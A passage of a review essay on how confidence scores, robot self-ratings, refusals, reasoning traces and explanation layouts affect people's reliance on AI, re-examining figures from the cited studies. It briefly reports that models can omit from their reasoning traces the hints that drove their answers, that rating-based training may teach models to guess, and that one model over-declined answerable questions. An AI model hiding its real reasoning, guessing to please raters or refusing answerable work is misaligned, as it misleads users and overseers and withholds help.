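Setting both α and β to 1, for example, raises a score of 60% to 80% and a score of 90% to 96%. The recommended answer never changes. The exaggeration makes the scores poorly calibrated but preserves discrimination, because an answer with a higher original score still has a higher displayed score.

The researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated scores. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They then recruited 50 people in Britain for each of two tasks. Exaggeration raised their final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant.

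The AI was better than the people at all four tasks, which is a large part of why this worked. Suppose an AI is right on a share a of questions and its user on a share h. If exaggeration makes her accept the AI's answer in an extra share s of their disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, her accuracy changes by

$$s\,(a-h).$$

In the city task, the AI was right 87.5% of the time and people alone 70.7%, so accepting an extra 10% of disputed answers would raise users' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. In the sarcasm task, the AI was only 5.4 points more accurate than people, so the same change would add about half a point. If a user were more accurate than the AI, accepting more of its answers would lower her accuracy.

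This doesn't fully explain why overconfidence hurt people in the city-photo experiment, where the AI also had an advantage of about 5 points. By the formula, a general increase in acceptance should have helped slightly. The extra answers people accepted must have been mainly wrong, perhaps because people were already accepting most of the right ones.

Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend exaggerating an AI's confidence in practice, and they acknowledge that doing so can mislead users. Their participants knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time but got no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. The researchers also assumed that people would respond to the confidence scores in the same way throughout.

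Dhuliawala and colleagues say their results do not contradict Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, because it did not measure the effects of bad scores over time. Exaggerating confidence scores could stop working in two ways. If users learn the pattern, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, they will mentally lower the scores and the designer will gain nothing. If they instead remember a few of the AI's confident mistakes, they may become too cautious and be worse off than with unexaggerated scores. Neither experiment tested which would happen with Vodrahalli and colleagues' scores.

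### Does a track record outweigh the scores?

Users who know how often a system has been right can also use that to judge its answers. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) compared this information with displayed confidence. They asked 1,224 American online workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, judging each case before and after seeing a machine-learning model's prediction.

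The researchers varied how accurate they told participants the model had been on earlier cases (60% or 90%), the range of its confidence scores (50% to 80% or 80% to 100%), and how many of the first 20 cases it got right (11 or 19). Participants learned this last number only after finishing all 20 cases, and then did another 20.

Before participants knew the total, higher scores raised their estimate of the chance that a prediction was right. For the less accurate models, the increase was 7.2 points. But higher scores did not reliably make people follow the predictions more often or report more trust.

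The same was true in the second half. The figures below are standardised differences between the high and low versions, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Effect in the second half on | Higher confidence scores | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's prediction | none found | 0.19 | 0.75 |
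| Self-reported trust | none found | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's estimate, and that a belief may have to cross some threshold before it affects a decision. Someone who raises her estimate from 62% to 69% still thinks the prediction is probably right, so she makes the same choice. The scores may also have anchored participants' answers, since participants saw a number between 0 and 1 before giving one of their own.

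Each participant in the experiment saw only high scores or only low ones, so someone whose scores were all above 80% had no low score to compare with an 85%. The experiment therefore does not show that people ignore differences between scores. People might give the scores more attention if a system showed 55% on one answer and 98% on the next.

Participants also relied heavily on a short record. In the second half, all the models made the same predictions and were right on 16 cases out of 20, but people who had seen 19 correct predictions in the first half still switched to the model's answer more often than people who had seen 11. High confidence scores still raised participants' belief in the next predictions, and the researchers found no sign that this effect was weaker for people who had just learned that the model was right only 11 times out of 20.

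## Does a system's report on its own competence help people decide when to use it?

An uncertainty score usually comes with an answer, and a user who doubts the answer can ignore it. But someone sending a robot across rough ground has to decide whether to use it before it sets off, because she may not get it back. Some systems therefore assess their own competence before a task and report the result.

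Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, define a machine's self-confidence as its perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals, given uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. They argue that the machine should assess its own competence because it is very hard for users to judge a complex machine in an unfamiliar situation. Their framework covers how well the machine has interpreted its instructions, how accurate its model of the world is, how good its planning method is, how likely the plan is to give an acceptable result, and how well the machine has done on similar tasks before.

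### How a robot rates its chances

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether a robot's rating of its expected result helps people. Each of the 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already been. Craters ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course while it was driving itself. Participants could take over the driving, hand it back or abort the mission at any time.

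In some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's rating, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The software produced the rating by simulating the task 100 times. Each run earned 100 points if the robot reached the goal or lost 100 if it fell into a crater, and it lost one point for every move. The researchers treated any score of zero or more as acceptable.

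Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give the formula for turning such scores into a rating. Write z for the score of a run, z* for the threshold and n for the number of runs. Then

$$U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z>z^*}(z-z^*),\qquad L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z),\qquad \text{rating}=\frac{U-L}{U+L}.$$

U measures how far runs beat the threshold, and L measures how far runs fall short of it. The rating is +1 if every run beats the threshold and −1 if every run falls short. Conlon and colleagues divided this range into five labeled bands, from "very bad" below −0.75 to "very good" above 0.75, with "fair" between −0.25 and 0.25.

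The formula printed in their own paper averages the scores themselves instead of their distances from the threshold, and it leaves out a logarithm. With a threshold of zero, it can never give a rating below zero. The table compares the two formulas for an invented robot that scores 70 when it reaches the goal and −110 when it falls into a crater.

| Successful runs out of 100 | Original formula | Formula printed in 2022 |
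|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.85 (very good) | 1.00 (very good) |
| 80 | 0.44 (good) | 0.85 (very good) |
| 60 | −0.02 (fair) | 0.44 (good) |
| 40 | −0.40 (bad) | 0.21 (fair) |
| 10 | −0.87 (very bad) | 0.04 (fair) |

The printed formula would still give "fair" confidence to a robot that fell into a crater in 90 of 100 runs. But participants saw "bad" and "very bad" ratings that came from the simulations, so the software must have used something else, probably the original formula.

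Even the original rating is not a probability of success. The instructions explained "fair" as an equal chance of meeting and missing the user's expectations, but the robot in the table gets "fair" when it succeeds 60% of the time, because the penalty for a crater is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that very different prospects can produce the same rating. A moderately positive rating could mean likely small gains with a slight risk of disaster, or likely small losses with a slight chance of a very large gain. A user who can't risk losing the robot would want to know which.

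### What people did with the ratings

When participants saw ratings based on the simulations, missions failed less often and participants aborted more of them than when they saw no ratings. Conlon and colleagues report a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic and the 904 tasks they report imply a value of about 0.15. Their test compared successes, failures and aborted missions together, so it does not show how many of the avoided failures became successes and how many became aborted missions.

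Aborting a task was often sensible. Participants began each task with five points and lost all five if it failed, three if they aborted it, and a tenth of a point for each move they drove themselves. If the robot has a probability p of reaching the goal alone, letting it drive earns 5p points on average, while aborting leaves two. Aborting is better whenever p is below 40%, unless the participant can drive the robot more safely herself. Even then, driving it 30 moves by hand would leave her with only two points, the same as aborting.

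The researchers measured how participants shared control with the robot by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes six, the result is 0.6. Participants left significantly more of the driving to the robot when its rating was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". Some still let it drive after a poor rating, though much less.

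Another group saw phrases that the software had picked at random. Participants tended to follow the ratings whether or not they were accurate. They had little chance to learn which ratings were accurate, since each person did only about eight tasks, half of them without a rating. People in the dot experiment described earlier learned to correct for misleading scores, but they had 50 trials with immediate feedback.

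Any rating might make people more careful by reminding them that the robot can fail, so the fall in failures may be partly due to this general caution. Conlon and colleagues could have checked this by including the random ratings in their test of outcomes, but they left them out. If random ratings had reduced failures as much as informed ones, the information in the ratings would not have mattered.

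Trust, measured by questionnaire, was slightly higher with informed ratings, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). The quality of the robot's driving had a much larger effect, with trust about one standard deviation higher for robots that followed their planned route than for robots that made half their moves at random. The researchers suggest that people may have rated the robot's driving and ignored its ability to assess itself. A second paper from the same group, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), did report increased trust, along with better performance and better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive.

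A rating made before a task can also go out of date if, say, debris falls across the route. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had a robot compare events during the task with its model's predictions. They used a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes that were less likely, according to the model, than the one that occurred. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the robot will move into the square ahead, 8% to the one on its left and 2% to the one on its right. If the robot ends up on the left, the index is 2%. When the index falls below a limit set by the designer, the robot simulates the rest of the task and reports a new rating.

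The robot saves computing time by reassessing its competence only when something unexpected happens. But if its model wrongly predicts a clear road, its first rating will be too high, and the robot won't correct that rating until it meets an obstacle. The researchers tested the method in simulated and live navigation, but only a small demonstration involved a human supervisor, so there is little evidence yet about how the updates affect people's decisions.

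### Confidence reports in cockpits and cars

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, asked 30 instructor pilots to fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continual updates of its confidence as conditions changed.

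The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. This is a demanding comparison, because the pilots without updates already had a figure for the network's overall reliability.

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that people also followed changing confidence in a simpler task. They gave 41 students one second to search a simulated radar image for a target, and then an aid stated a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% that a target was there. With clear images, the students reported a target 34% of the time at the lowest confidence and 77% at the highest. But false alarms also rose, from 26% of images with no target at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest.

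Spain and Bliss compare these false alarms to automation bias, in which people use a machine's advice as a substitute for thinking. However, the aid's confidence was accurate, since 75% of the images it rated at 75% contained a target. A student who always reported a target at that level would have been right 75% of the time, despite raising a false alarm on every empty image. The published averages imply that students were right only about 70% of the time. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed target, students should have followed the aid more closely.

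The students also responded to the aid's reputation. When the images were poor and the aid was 50% or 75% confident, they followed it more if the researchers had described it as an advanced expert system rather than as obsolete. Its stated confidence and accuracy were the same in both cases.

Drivers of automated cars may be doing something else when the car needs help. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which a seven-bar display showed drivers the car's uncertainty. Drivers with the display spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than drivers without it, but they took over faster when they had to. The display seemed to help them judge when it was safe to look away.

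Kunze and colleagues' own experiment complicates this result. They put 34 people in a driving simulator in which fog made the car's sensors less reliable. Half saw an animated heartbeat whose rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. Everyone searched for shapes on a tablet while the car drove. The car failed only once, with a warning seven seconds before a collision.

As in Helldin and colleagues' study, people with the heartbeat display were better prepared and took over more safely. But they had a higher workload and did worse on the tablet task, so the display took attention away from other things. Both groups could see the fog, so the display mainly added a measure of how much the fog affected the car. It might help more with faults that drivers cannot see, but drivers would also find it harder to tell whether the display was right.

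### What people conclude when a model declines to answer

A chatbot can signal the limits of its competence by declining a question. If it declines the questions it would get wrong, its other answers deserve more confidence. Suppose the chatbot would get 80 out of 100 questions right, but it declines ten, including eight it would have got wrong. It then gets 78 of the remaining 90 right, or 87%. If it declined ten at random, it would still get about 80% of the rest right.

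In *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh expect that when an AI reports low certainty about a suggestion, people will rely on that suggestion less but may trust the AI more, much as they might trust a person who admits mistakes. They have designed a game to test this, in which players use advice from two AI agents to decide how many aircraft to deploy.

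Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested a similar idea with refusals and found no evidence for it. They showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions with responses written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each pair, one group also saw a reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that its information conflicted. Half of the remaining answers were true, and the researchers had the models make up the other half.

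Participants rated true answers as more accurate than false ones by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The AI's refusals didn't change their ratings of true or false answers, or make the AI seem more confident in the answers it gave.

Participants in this experiment were right not to draw any conclusion from the refusals, because the researchers had rotated them among the questions so that they removed as many true answers as false ones. But participants had no way of knowing this, and their ratings suggest that people don't automatically take refusals as a sign of careful selection. Someone who used a system for weeks and checked its answers might learn that its refusals were informative, but the experiment couldn't test this with eighteen questions in one session.

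People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false answers, and least with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with two explained refusals, average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21, slightly lower than the 3.38 with none.

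This dislike did not affect people's overall opinion of the system, except among those who said they strongly preferred definite answers. That group rated the system without refusals 0.41 points higher than the systems with refusals. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones.

Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on users' ratings could learn to guess at answers to questions it should decline. But their participants had nothing to lose from a false answer, and might have preferred a refusal if they had needed to act on the information. A model that declines too often is also less useful. The researchers cite an evaluation in which Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had the lowest rate of false answers when it responded, but declined 57% of the questions it could have answered.

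### Does no warning mean that an answer is safe?

A system can also give an answer and flag it as possibly wrong. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Leiser and colleagues in which highlighting possibly false content helped people treat a chatbot's responses more cautiously. But this may also make people less cautious about content that isn't highlighted.

Users can reasonably be somewhat more confident in answers that an AI doesn't flag. Suppose an AI gets ten out of 100 answers wrong, and flags five of those along with five right ones. Of the 90 unflagged answers, 85 are right, so a user's confidence in them should rise from 90% to 94%. The user would be mistaken to treat them as certain, since they still include half the errors.

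Whether this mistake does harm depends on how she checked answers before. If she used to check 30 at random, she found about three of the ten errors. If she now checks only the ten flagged answers, she finds five errors with a third of the work. But if she used to check 70, she found about seven errors, so she now misses about two more. She catches fewer errors than before if the share of answers she used to check is larger than the share of errors the system flags, which here is half. That threshold is lower for a user who was already good at choosing which answers to check.

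Studies of related features have had mixed results. Several of the programmers who saw highlighted code assumed that the rest was correct, and Helldin and colleagues' drivers looked away from the road for longer. But in Kim and colleagues' study of medical questions, people who saw hedges on some answers became warier of the answers without them, and Nahar and colleagues' participants didn't change their view of the remaining answers. The difference may be due to the type of signal, since highlights appear to cover the whole text and so make the unmarked parts look checked, whereas a refusal concerns only one question.

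Nahar and colleagues asked people how accurate answers seemed, but not whether they would check or act on them, so the experiment did not test whether refusals make people check other answers less. A direct test would give everyone the same unflagged answers, tell only some people that the system flags its own errors, and count how many answers each group checks. It would also need to vary how many errors the system fails to flag, because users who have never seen an unflagged error have little reason to keep checking.

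## Does showing an AI's reasoning help people catch its errors?

A refusal or a warning marks an answer as doubtful but doesn't show where the mistake is. Many chatbots now display some reasoning with their answers, which a user could in principle read to find the faulty step.

### What users see

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its answer. DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025, shows the whole trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary. A model can also write an explanation afterward, even for another model's answer.

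A reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its answer, though people often read it that way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint to the answer in the question. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their traces. Other work in the review found that a model can keep generating reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. The trace can still affect the answer, because a model generates each new word from the text before it. Traces also tend to reflect the model's process more faithfully when the model needs the reasoning to solve the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes testing a trace by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

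A summary of an AI's reasoning is a less direct record of how it reached its answer than the full reasoning, since the summary may leave out false starts. An explanation written afterwards can justify the answer without describing that process.

A user can sometimes check whether an answer is right without an accurate account of how the model produced it. If a solution gives 7 times 8 as 54, she can spot the mistake whatever the model did internally. An accurate account matters more when the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a hint, because the steps on the screen may show no sign of the problem.

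### Do traces persuade people or inform them?

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates for five groups of 25. Each person judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely mostly on what they were shown. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

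One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, an argument by DeepSeek V3 that the answer was right, or arguments by V3 for and against the answer.

The researchers define false trust as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}.$$

Over-reliance also starts with the number of wrong answers that people accepted, but divides that number by all the wrong answers. It can be calculated from the paper's figures for recall (R), the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy (A), the share of judgments that were correct. Because half of the answers were wrong, over-reliance is 1 + R − 2A.

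| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.9% | about 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | about 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | about 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 75.0% | about 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
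| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | about 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people a trace of the AI's reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. A second table, which seems to count slightly different sets of responses, shows no rise for wrong answers (54.2% without a trace and 54.0% with one). People who saw traces judged the answers exactly as accurately as people who saw arguments for and against. These results don't support the study's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference.

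Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, even though the answer-only group had the highest false trust. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. The false trust ratio is a poor measure of how well people catch errors, because it falls when they accept more right answers, even if they reject no more wrong ones.

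Traces and two-sided arguments seemed to help in different ways. People who saw a trace accepted both right and wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than people who saw two-sided arguments. These effects cancel out when half of the answers are wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, the share of correct judgments would be nearly 7 points higher with traces. Two-sided arguments would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

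The experiment had very few participants. If every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers would run from about 2 to 28 points. For arguments for and against, the interval for the effect on acceptance of wrong answers would run from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 8. The true intervals are wider because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The main text reports no significance tests. Reliably detecting a 6-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers would take roughly 240 people per group. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that traces help people recognise right answers, but it does not show whether any of the formats helps them catch wrong ones.

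Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the arguments. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants likewise found R1's traces harder to interpret and more tiring than summaries or explanations of them.

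A confusing reasoning trace may be a sign that the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues' figures imply that the answer was wrong 56% of the time when people found the trace unhelpful and 45% of the time when they found it helpful. People reacted far more strongly than that difference justified, accepting 87% of the answers with a trace they found helpful and 36% of the others.

Other evidence on two-sided arguments is mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which giving reasons against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance compared with the usual supporting explanations. But in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical study, showing the step scores with arguments on both sides did not reduce over-reliance.

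The worry about one-sided explanations has better support. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and three-quarters also saw its explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

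Participants had little chance of spotting a bad prediction by reading these explanations. GPT-4o used the same facts about each person that participants could see in a table, and good reasoning from those facts can still lead to a wrong prediction. With a maths solution, by contrast, a reader can check each line.

### Does a clearer layout help?

If long traces are hard to read, a better layout might make their errors easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual problems in every format, and the researchers kept only the problems that it answered correctly in all six. They planted a single mistake in some traces and asked participants to find it.

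| Format | People who preferred it overall | False alarms on correct traces | Planted mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

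People did best at both tasks with plain steps, although slightly more of them preferred a plan followed by a solution. Lim and colleagues stress that participants voted the subproblem format best for locating errors even though it caused the most false alarms. The vote was nearly right, since the format came a close second for locating errors.

The false-alarm rates are based on very few cases. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, and 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to two false alarms in 26 judgments and five in 24. The gap between plain steps and plans in how well people located mistakes is less likely to be due to chance. But GPT-5 wrote each format from a different prompt, so the wording and detail changed along with the layout.

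Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that people liked structured reasoning but judged answers no better with it. His system split a solution into self-contained steps, each with its own goal, premises and result. Users could click a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and could correct a faulty step so that the model would redo the rest. Eighty people checked Llama 3.3-70B's solutions to four school maths problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. People given the structured version rated it easier to use and more useful than others rated ordinary step-by-step text.

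People shown structured steps judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people shown ordinary text. When they noticed a mistake, their feedback led to a correct answer 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary-text group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Of the 37 people with structured steps, 13 recognised a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Schröppel suggests that length may explain the lower results, because the structured solutions were about three times as long.

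Rearranging the same content worked better in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 125 students school maths solutions as plain text or in one of three interactive formats, which kept the problem in view beside the solution and showed each quantity in the same colour throughout. Students with plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, while those with interactive formats judged between 80.6% and 85.6% correctly. The best format was a graph that linked each number to the calculation that used it.

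These scores are a poor measure of whether students could tell right solutions from wrong ones, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Assuming every solution is wrong helps less with finding the faulty step, and there the graph had a larger advantage, at 85.2% against 66.1% for plain text. Together with Schröppel's result, this suggests that layout helps when it makes numbers easier to compare without adding much to read.

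### What gives people something to check?

Outside mathematics, readers often can't check a step by working it out again. They can still follow a link, or notice that two sentences disagree. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both cues in a preregistered experiment with 308 Americans. (Three of the researchers had also worked on the study of hedged medical answers.)

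Participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta. Its responses came from ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2024, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in a response but were asked not to do their own searches.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
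|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

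Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. People who open links may already be more careful, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a link still answered incorrectly, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. Made-up or irrelevant links would presumably help less, and some participants said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links.

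Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is only half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the difference may be partly due to the three questions involved.

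Some errors in an AI's reasoning are harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with the reasoning behind it. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% spotted a planted contradiction and 66.3% an invented detail, but only 39.4% noticed that an important step was missing. When the reasoning had no error, 15.5% still reported one. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors, but did not change how much they agreed with or trusted the AI.

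Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself and check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice an omission they have to know what the reasoning should have included. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models produced without any planted errors. The study's detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, where nobody asks readers to look for a mistake.

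Seeing an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to agree with it even when they know it lacks important information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants learned that the AI had no information about personality fit, a crucial factor they could see themselves. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect, so length mattered little here, unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

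*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant findings that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used it to revise AI-written text, and did a similar task with ordinary source links. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the tool and 4.22 with the links, a significant difference, but they kept just as much of the AI's text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had suggested about 20 minutes for each task, and they think participants may have spent much of their effort learning the interface.

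## When do more accurate expectations lead to better decisions?

Unlike PaperTrail, some uncertainty displays have changed how much people relied on the AI, but their decisions still got no better.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age and occupation, and for each, how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned that much. Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. They made their own prediction, saw any information the AI provided, and chose whose prediction to use. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

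Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers drew equal numbers of profiles from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so the AI was unsure more often than usual. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for people alone.

Without confidence scores, people switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With the scores, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, even if they had to choose without seeing its prediction. But the final answers of people who saw the scores were no more accurate than those of people who didn't. The experiment compared 36 people with scores to 36 without, so it could have missed a small improvement.

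According to Zhang and colleagues, extra trust changed few answers when the AI's confidence was high because people mostly agreed with it already. When the AI's confidence was low, the profiles were hard for people too. On average, people were less accurate than the AI in all five confidence bands, so they gained nothing by relying on themselves when its score was low.

### What can the user do instead?

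Suppose an AI handles 100 cases. It gets 90% right of the 70 it is confident about and 55% right of the 30 it is unsure about. Its user accepts the 70 confident answers, and the table shows her results with different ways of handling the other 30.

| What she does with the 30 uncertain cases | Right out of 30 | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answers | 16.5 | 79.5 |
| Decides herself, and is right 40% of the time | 12 | 75 |
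| Decides herself, and is right 55% of the time | 16.5 | 79.5 |
| Decides herself, and is right 75% of the time | 22.5 | 85.5 |
| Looks up the right answer | 30 | 93 |

Her expectations of the AI are equally accurate in every row, but the quality of her alternative changes. Checking is the most valuable alternative here, and the display makes it more efficient because 30 checks on the uncertain cases find 13.5 errors, while 30 random checks would find about six.

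She might also do better by weighing the AI's answer against her own, if they make different mistakes. If each is right on 55% of the uncertain cases, the questions are yes-or-no, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right about 80% of the time. If she always knew which to believe, she would get 24 of the 30 uncertain cases right, and 87 out of 100 overall. If she and the AI make the same mistakes, she can gain nothing this way.

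Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told its users that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference. But the second model was 83% accurate on ordinary profiles, compared with 84% for the first, so the extra fact gave participants very little advantage.

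An uncertainty display can improve decisions only if its scores separate right answers from wrong ones, the user has a better alternative to the AI's answer when the display marks that answer as doubtful, and the user recognises that she has one.

### When do people and AI do better together than apart?

"Better" can mean better than the person alone or better than the AI alone, and the second is usually harder. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what it takes to beat both on yes-or-no questions. If the user never changes an answer that she and the AI agree on, only their disagreements matter:

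$$\text{joint accuracy} - \text{AI's accuracy} = K_{\text{right}} - K_{\text{wrong}},$$

$$\text{joint accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy} = S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{wrong}}.$$

K is the share of all cases in which the user disagrees with the AI and keeps her own answer, and S is the share in which she switches to the AI's. Her final answers are more accurate than the AI's only if she is right more often than not when she keeps her own. For them to be more accurate than her initial answers, she must be right more often than not when she switches.

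Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and decided again. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the others. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, cover only cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
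|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
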